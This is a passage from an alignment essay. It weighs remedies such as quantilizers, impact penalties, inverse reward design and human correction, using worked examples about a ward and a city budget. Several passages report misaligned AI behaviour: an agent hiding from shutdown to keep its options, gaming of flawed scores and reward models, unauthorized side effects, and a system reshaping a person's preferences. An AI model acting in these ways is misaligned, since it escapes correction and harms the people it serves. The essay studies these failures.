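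An optimizer could not track all of these latents. If we divide a small part of the world into ten pieces, there are 28,501 ways to choose two separate groups of pieces and ask what they share. With twenty pieces there are about 1.7 billion. Many of these pairs share nothing of interest, but others do, and an optimizer that had to preserve everything that any pair shared could hardly change anything. It would need to give the latents different weights, and a weight that is far too small can be nearly as bad as none, as with the city's clinic.

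Steiner raised this problem, that there are too many natural abstractions, in the post before *Take 5*. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively answers that abstractions are natural to different degrees. A concept is natural if most learning algorithms that can efficiently learn about our universe favour it, and it is more natural the more strongly they favour it and the more simply it is represented in efficient descriptions of the universe. On this view, the most natural abstractions are the ones that AI systems would use.

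The post applies this to "ideal values", the part of human values that, if we were fully informed, we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. It guesses that the most natural abstraction nearby is a minimal model of what different models of human values have in common, rather than ideal values themselves. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since the machine would not learn the thing we want it to pursue. The reply was that pursuing the minimal model would still be existentially safe.

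That may be right, but an outcome can be safe in this sense and still lose things people value. Ranking abstractions by how many learners favour them puts general facts about people at the top and one mother's memories near the bottom. A minimal model of what all models of human values have in common would contain even fewer such personal details. It would protect an individual only if it included something like the broad wish that each person should have what matters to them, and if the machine then found out what that was.

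Blackwell's theorem explains why no neutral ranking could solve the problem. Suppose one summary contains the code and the second patient's allergy bit, and another contains the code and the third patient's bit. Neither is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some decision, and the choice between them has to depend on someone's values. A participant in the discussion of *The conversation* similarly suggested that there may be a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and that a limited agent learns the few that help it achieve its goals.

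### Concepts that fit one scale

Critics who draw on the philosophy of physics have recently questioned whether an abstraction can be natural except relative to a scale. They argue that even the summary variables of a gas, Wentworth's favourite example, depend on an observer's choices. The entropy of a classical gas depends on how finely one divides its possible states into cells, and classical physics does not fix the size of a cell. This objection is weaker than it looks, because for a fixed number of particles, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and does not change the temperature.

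Their argument about moving between scales is better. Ray optics treats light as lines and wave optics treats it as waves, but the wave theory does not turn smoothly into the ray theory as the wavelength shrinks. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while the light forms fine fringes that the ray theory cannot describe. The critics conclude that concepts suited to one scale need not merge into concepts suited to the next, and that an AI with data from every scale might end up with a patchwork instead of one shared set of abstractions.

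They also have a simpler explanation for why current AI models form similar concepts. The models learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, using cameras that record the colours human eyes can see. A model that learned only from simulations of quantum systems might form quite different concepts. If this is right, models will probably go on sharing human concepts for as long as engineers train them on human records. This supports the second step in practice, though engineers could choose different training data.

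Something people value at the human scale can also depend on details at a much smaller one. When a woman remembers the house she grew up in, a pattern of connections among a great many nerve cells preserves the memory. A machine that had learned from human records could understand the statement that she remembers the house. To repair her brain cell by cell, it would also need to know which changes to the connections would erase the memory, and neuroscientists don't yet know that.

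## Ways to protect the dropped details, and what they cost

When a shared summary leaves out things people value, designers can try to protect those things. They can change the summary, limit how hard the optimizer searches, penalize changes nobody asked for, or treat the goal as open to correction.

Three cases are good tests of these remedies. The first is the patient who is awake and terrified for three minutes under a paralysing drug and then forgets. The second is the nurse whom one patient has seen for twenty years, and whom the clinic could replace with an equally good one. The third is the city that spends two units on lighting and two on a clinic, and leaves six unspent. The true value of its budget is 1.39 with this starting split and 3.22 at best, and it falls without limit if all the money goes to lighting.

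### Summaries over smaller parts

A natural latent drops what only one part reveals, so a designer can try to choose parts that all reveal the detail they want to keep. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of systems in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The stable component is then an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. A medical file behaves this way, so a latent over the second patient's file today and the same file a year from now keeps the allergy.

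The latent keeps less information as the interval between versions of the file grows. Suppose each of the file's 5 private bits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a copying error each year. After a year, the file would leave about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about today's 5 bits, and after a century it would leave about 2.2.

A latent over the clinic's yearly staff lists would include the nurse's name for as long as she works there. The patient's terror is harder to keep because it lasts three minutes and leaves no trace in later years. A latent over regions of her brain, or over successive seconds of those minutes, might include it, but somebody would have to choose those observables before the operation and record them. In the city, the clinic's funding affects every department, so a latent over the departments would include its budget. The designer would still have to give that latent a weight in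 the objective, and a weight ten times too small leaves a true value of only 2.11.

Giving every file on the ward its own latent over time would not work either, because an optimizer that had to hold all those latents fixed could not even correct a wrong entry.

Smaller parts can also weaken the mathematical guarantee, because Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables. The translation theorem assumes an agreed division into parts, so a designer who invents an unusual division to capture one patient's terror would have to check that the machine's latents explain what those parts have in common.

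### Summaries built around a question

Before natural latents, Wentworth defined abstraction relative to a set of questions. *What is Abstraction?* starts with a detailed model M of a system and a class of queries about it. The abstract model keeps all the information relevant to the queries and discards the rest. We can write it as a list of probabilities P(q | M), one for each query q. A street map is roughly such a summary for questions about routes and distances, which is why it leaves out potholes and water mains.

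On the ward, answering "Which drug clears the infection?" requires the 3-bit code. Adding the query "Is the second patient allergic to penicillin?" preserves the allergy with one more bit, bringing the summary to 4 of the 18 bits in the three records. The smudge stays out because nobody asked about it.

Wentworth noticed a weakness in the definition. If any queries are allowed, anything counts as an abstract map of anything else, for whichever questions it happens to answer. He therefore became interested in natural abstractions, which he described as large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. In the discussion of his post, a commenter imagined two friends who want as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash (a short code calculated from the string) is prime. That property is useless to almost everyone else, but a summary built around the friends' queries would keep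 it as faithfully as a summary built around a doctor's queries would keep an allergy.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a trade-off. The designer names a target Y that matters and looks for the summary T of the system X that minimizes

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y).

The first term is the size of the summary, the second is how much information it carries about the target, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. If Y is the second patient's allergy and T contains nothing else, the two mutual informations are equal, and the expression becomes (1 − β) × I(T; Y). The best summary then keeps the whole bit if β is above 1 and nothing if β is below 1.

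The bottleneck measures relevance in bits, and the number of bits can be a poor guide to what is at stake. A fatal allergy found in one patient in 10,000 carries only about 0.0015 bits of entropy per patient, while the smudge carries a full bit. If a designer accepts a loss of a hundredth of a bit about each patient's allergies, the summary can drop this one. An exact query would keep it. To make the bottleneck protect the allergy, the designer would have to specify how much worse it is to lose an allergy than a smudge, which requires knowing the value in advance.

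Adding a private detail to the summary also removes the guarantee that made natural latents attractive. To prove this, let X1 and X2 be the first two records, and let Alice's latent consist of the shared code C and the second patient's allergy bit A.

1. X1 is itself a mediator between the two records, so Bob may use it as his latent.
2. Record 1 reveals the code but nothing about the allergy, so H(C, A | X1) = H(A | X1) = 1 bit.
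3. Alice's latent is therefore not a function of Bob's, and the guarantee of translation fails.

If Alice adds d bits of detail that are independent of X1, the uncertainty about her latent given Bob's is at least d bits. A designer who wants a guarantee accurate to within 0.1 bits can therefore add at most 0.1 bits of such detail, however they encode it.

Translation may still be possible without the guarantee. A machine that has read record 2 and can predict its contents must represent the allergy somehow. But researchers could not find it just by looking for variables that mediate between the records. They would need another method, such as comparing the machine's activations with a list of known allergies. They could also restore the guarantee by switching to observables that share the detail, such as the same file on two dates, but that brings back the problem of choosing the parts.

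Learning the right questions from people's judgments is also risky, because people praise some things as good in themselves and others because they lead to something good. Anaesthetists, for instance, like stillness because it is a sign of unconsciousness, but a machine might learn to value stillness for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, a reward learned from judgments that mix the two kinds of praise, even slightly, leads to severe misalignment.

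How well this remedy does on the three tests depends on the questions. Asking "Is the same nurse still here?" protects the nurse, and asking about the sum of the two services' logarithms leads the city to spend five units on each. Asking "Is the patient terrified?" helps only if some instrument responds to terror, because otherwise the machine will assign terror the same probability whether she is terrified or asleep.

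### Sampling instead of searching

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept the objective unchanged and limited how hard the system optimizes it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

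Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property on which the method rests. If the base distribution picks action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost, never negative, that the objective leaves out. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a)/q = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution).

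A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times, even if nobody knows what the harm is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas a hard search might choose only among bad options.

Suppose the city's planners usually propose between 2 and 7 units for lighting and, independently, between 1.5 and 2.5 for the clinic, with all amounts in each range equally likely. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks plans by lighting chooses between 6.5 and 7 units for lighting and leaves the clinic in its usual range. The true value is then between 2.28 and 2.86, which is below the best budget's value but well above the starting value. If one in 10,000 of the planners' usual plans closes the clinic, the quantilizer picks such a plan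 at most one time in 1,000.

The bound protects less when the hidden harm is already common. Roughly 5% of patients respond to a request just after intubation, so a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks anaesthetics by the usual monitors could raise that rate to 50% without breaking the bound. The bound gives no protection to things that people routinely replace. If one ordinary plan in ten would move the clinic and hire new staff, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so every time. Sampling protects against outcomes that are rare in the base distribution, but patients commonly lose their nurses, even though the loss can matter enormously to them. Sampling also doesn't protect record 2's private bits, because an ordinary random draw would rarely restore them.

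Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One worry is that applying a quantilizer separately to each decision can make a very unlikely series of decisions certain. Suppose closing the clinic takes ten successive cuts, and at each stage one planner in ten would make the next cut. If a planner were picked at random at each stage, all ten cuts would happen once in ten billion series. If each cut is the option that raises lighting the most, a machine that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each stage separately will make all ten every time.

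The bound also requires an assumption about what the objective omits. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If the omitted part can make actions arbitrarily better or worse than they look, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is the case for a fully general autonomous system, because its actions have complicated long-term effects. Even imitation requires a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where one would come from.

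In all three games Carey tested, quantilizers trained on human play got higher true scores than systems trained to maximize a flawed score. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated hopper move forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

More recent work studies a closely related method, best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the best. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so N plays the role of 1/q. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that quality declines once N exceeds 16 when a quarter of the human preference labels are noisy, which is about the rate of disagreement in real data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several scoring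 models reduces this exploitation of the score but doesn't eliminate it.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), methods that optimize less strongly will probably lose too much performance to be worthwhile as a safety measure. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about such methods. They get their gains by limiting an agent's capability, which they do by keeping its choices close to those of an agent that knows nothing about the world.

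### Penalizing change

Instead of sampling ordinary actions, a designer can let the machine search freely but charge it for disturbing the world. At each step, the machine receives

(reward for the task) − k × (distance between the present state and a baseline state),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Most of the basic work on these penalties dates from 2017 to 2020 and used small simulated worlds.

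Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined distance by which states the machine can still reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the machine is already there, smaller if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. With s as the present state and s′ as the baseline, the penalty is the average over all states y of

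max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

If a machine is penalized for making states unreachable, breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the machine can no longer reach any state with that vase intact. The penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

If the baseline is the starting state, the machine has a reason to prevent irreversible changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the machine had never acted, a machine rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt will collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and add a forecast of delayed effects.

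Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the machine a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. Let Qi(s, a) be how well it could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

Σi |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)|,

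which they divide by a scaling factor and multiply by a weight. The auxiliary goals can be random. In their small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the machine avoid side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Spoiling the crate's position interferes with many different goals, so it probably interferes with the right one as well.

The absolute value in the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it because a machine that is penalized only for losses could hide from the people who want to switch it off, since staying on leaves it better able to pursue every goal than being off.

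A penalty for making states unreachable is the most natural of the remedies so far for protecting a particular thing. If a dog dies, the states that contain her become unreachable, so the penalty applies even if nobody listed her in advance. But this depends on how the machine describes states. If its description says only that a dog lives in the house, getting a new puppy counts as restoring the old state. The penalty can also fail to protect rewritable records. A machine that can write any 5 bits into record 2 can reach all 32 possible contents both before and after it erases the originals. If we ignore how many steps each takes, the penalty is zero, even though nobody knows any longer which contents were true.

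In the budget example, suppose the machine loses k points for every unit by which the logarithm of the clinic's funding falls below its usual level. At (8, 2), moving a little money from the clinic to lighting gains 1/8 of a point per unit and loses k/2, so any k above 1/4 keeps the city at (8, 2), with a true value of 2.77. With k = 0.1, the split moves to about (9.1, 0.9), and the true value falls to 2.11.

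Even a strong penalty would not bring the clinic to five units, and a penalty on absolute change would discourage that improvement. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate wanted change with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty's weight has to be low enough to allow making the omelette and high enough to prevent breaking the vase. No single weight can do both if some wanted changes incur a larger penalty than some terrible ones. For example, curing a disease for good makes far more states unreachable than one patient's death does. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, a weight above 1 kept the machine from finishing its task.

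A baseline of doing nothing also fails to penalize neglect. The clinic's roof leaks whether or not the machine acts, so a machine that lets the building decay matches the baseline and receives no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that studies of side effects use inaction to measure and limit impact, whereas other studies of misaligned goals use a similar baseline to judge how well a system has done. Inaction can be a reasonable limit on a machine's impact and still be a poor outcome, as with the city's starting budget, which leaves six units idle.

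The hidden feeling gets almost no protection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects only the agent's own options. If a patient feels three minutes of terror that leave no trace, the machine loses no options and so incurs no penalty. The paper applies similar reasoning to harm suffered by the recipient of care, which is closer to what the patient needs, but the machine must first recognise the harm.

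*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. A score based only on task completion would miss the side effects in those successful runs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures have been limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the machine to observe the state of its world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight as harms occur.

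### Treating the goal as uncertain

A machine could also treat a gap in its objective as a sign that the designer forgot something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea. In its example, a designer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it on maps of grass and dirt. If the robot follows this reward literally and later encounters lava, which Alice never mentioned, it will drive into it.

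Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights w, and P(w) is the probability of those weights before seeing her design. Let φ be the features that her reward produces in the training environment. Then

P(w | her reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she might have written. Weights become more probable if her reward leads to results that score well under them in the places where she tested it. Those places had no lava, so none of the rewards she could have written would have led the robot into any. The lava term therefore cancels, and the robot learns nothing about whether she minds lava.

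The same is true of the city's clinic if its funding stayed at two units throughout testing. Suppose the machine considers two possibilities, that people don't care about the clinic or that they care about it as much as about lighting. Testing leaves both as probable as before. A cautious machine can plan for the worst case, measuring each budget against the usual clinic funding. It will not cut the clinic's funding, which would be a loss if people care, or raise it, which would be a waste if they don't. It chooses (8, 2), with a true value of 2.77. A machine that considers the two possibilities equally likely and maximizes the average would choose about (6.7, 3.3), with a true value of 3.10. If people don't care about the clinic, the cautious plan is better, at 2.08 against 1.90. But the more the clinic matters, the worse the cautious plan does by comparison, because it never raises the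 clinic above its usual funding. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several such rules, including the worst case and comparison with baseline features.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot avoided lava even when Alice had built no lava detector and it had to reason from raw observations. This matters because nobody will have built detectors for most dropped details. For the same reason, a machine that had only ever seen one nurse with the patient would hesitate to replace her, provided that its observations distinguished her from other nurses. But the machine cannot be cautious about a difference that its observations don't show, such as terror behind a paralysed face. A cautious machine would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a new cure.

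A machine that is unsure could also ask, but it does not learn to do so automatically. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested small language-model agents on tasks where the request did not make clear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask.

People can also watch what the machine does and change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem shows how an incomplete objective can end in disaster, study a person who updates the objective at regular intervals based on how the machine has allocated resources. They report that, at least in theory, this produces value for the person even under adversarial assumptions about the machine. They take this as support for designing objectives through continuing interaction and for avoiding large impacts.

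Updating the objective helps in the city example. Suppose the council reviews the budget after every half unit and tells the machine to fund whichever service would now benefit more. Twelve such steps take the city from (2, 2) to (5, 5), the best budget it can afford, although no single objective included both services. But if the machine can move eight units between reviews, it can finish the lighting and close the clinic before the first review. Reviews therefore have to be frequent relative to the machine's speed, and the losses have to be reversible.

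Reviews can't undo every loss, since a nurse who leaves may not come back and a patient who dies won't. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, because correcting its reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. They intended their penalty to keep correction possible, so the penalty and the reviews work better together than alone. The penalty slows irreversible losses, and the reviews let people make the changes they turn out to want.

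Correction also relies on people who can notice a loss and object to it. The patient who has forgotten her terror will not ask for a different anaesthetic. A machine may even change what people object to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an AI system that turns a man called Derek into a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. It does so because this scores best by his original preferences, although he would now be unhappy with the life it led him to. The paper shows that in such cases, optimizing a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by their later ones.

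The table applies each remedy to the three tests, using the weights and distributions assumed above for the city.

| Remedy | Terror that leaves no trace | One patient's nurse | City budget (1.39 at the start, 3.22 at best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries over smaller parts | Kept if someone chose and recorded the right parts of the brain beforehand | Kept if the parts are years at one clinic | 2.11 if the clinic's weight is a tenth of what it should be, 3.22 if it is right |
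| Summaries built around a question | Kept only if an instrument responds to it | Kept if someone thinks to ask | 3.22 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Up to ten times as common as before | Replaced up to ten times as often as before | 2.28 to 2.86 |
| Penalty for change | Almost no protection | Protected if the machine distinguishes her and cannot easily bring her back | 2.77 if the penalty is strong enough |
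| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Protected only if the machine's observations reveal it | Protected if the machine's observations distinguish her | 2.77 |
| Regular correction by people | No protection, because nobody knows to object | Protected only if someone objects before she goes | 3.22 with frequent reviews |
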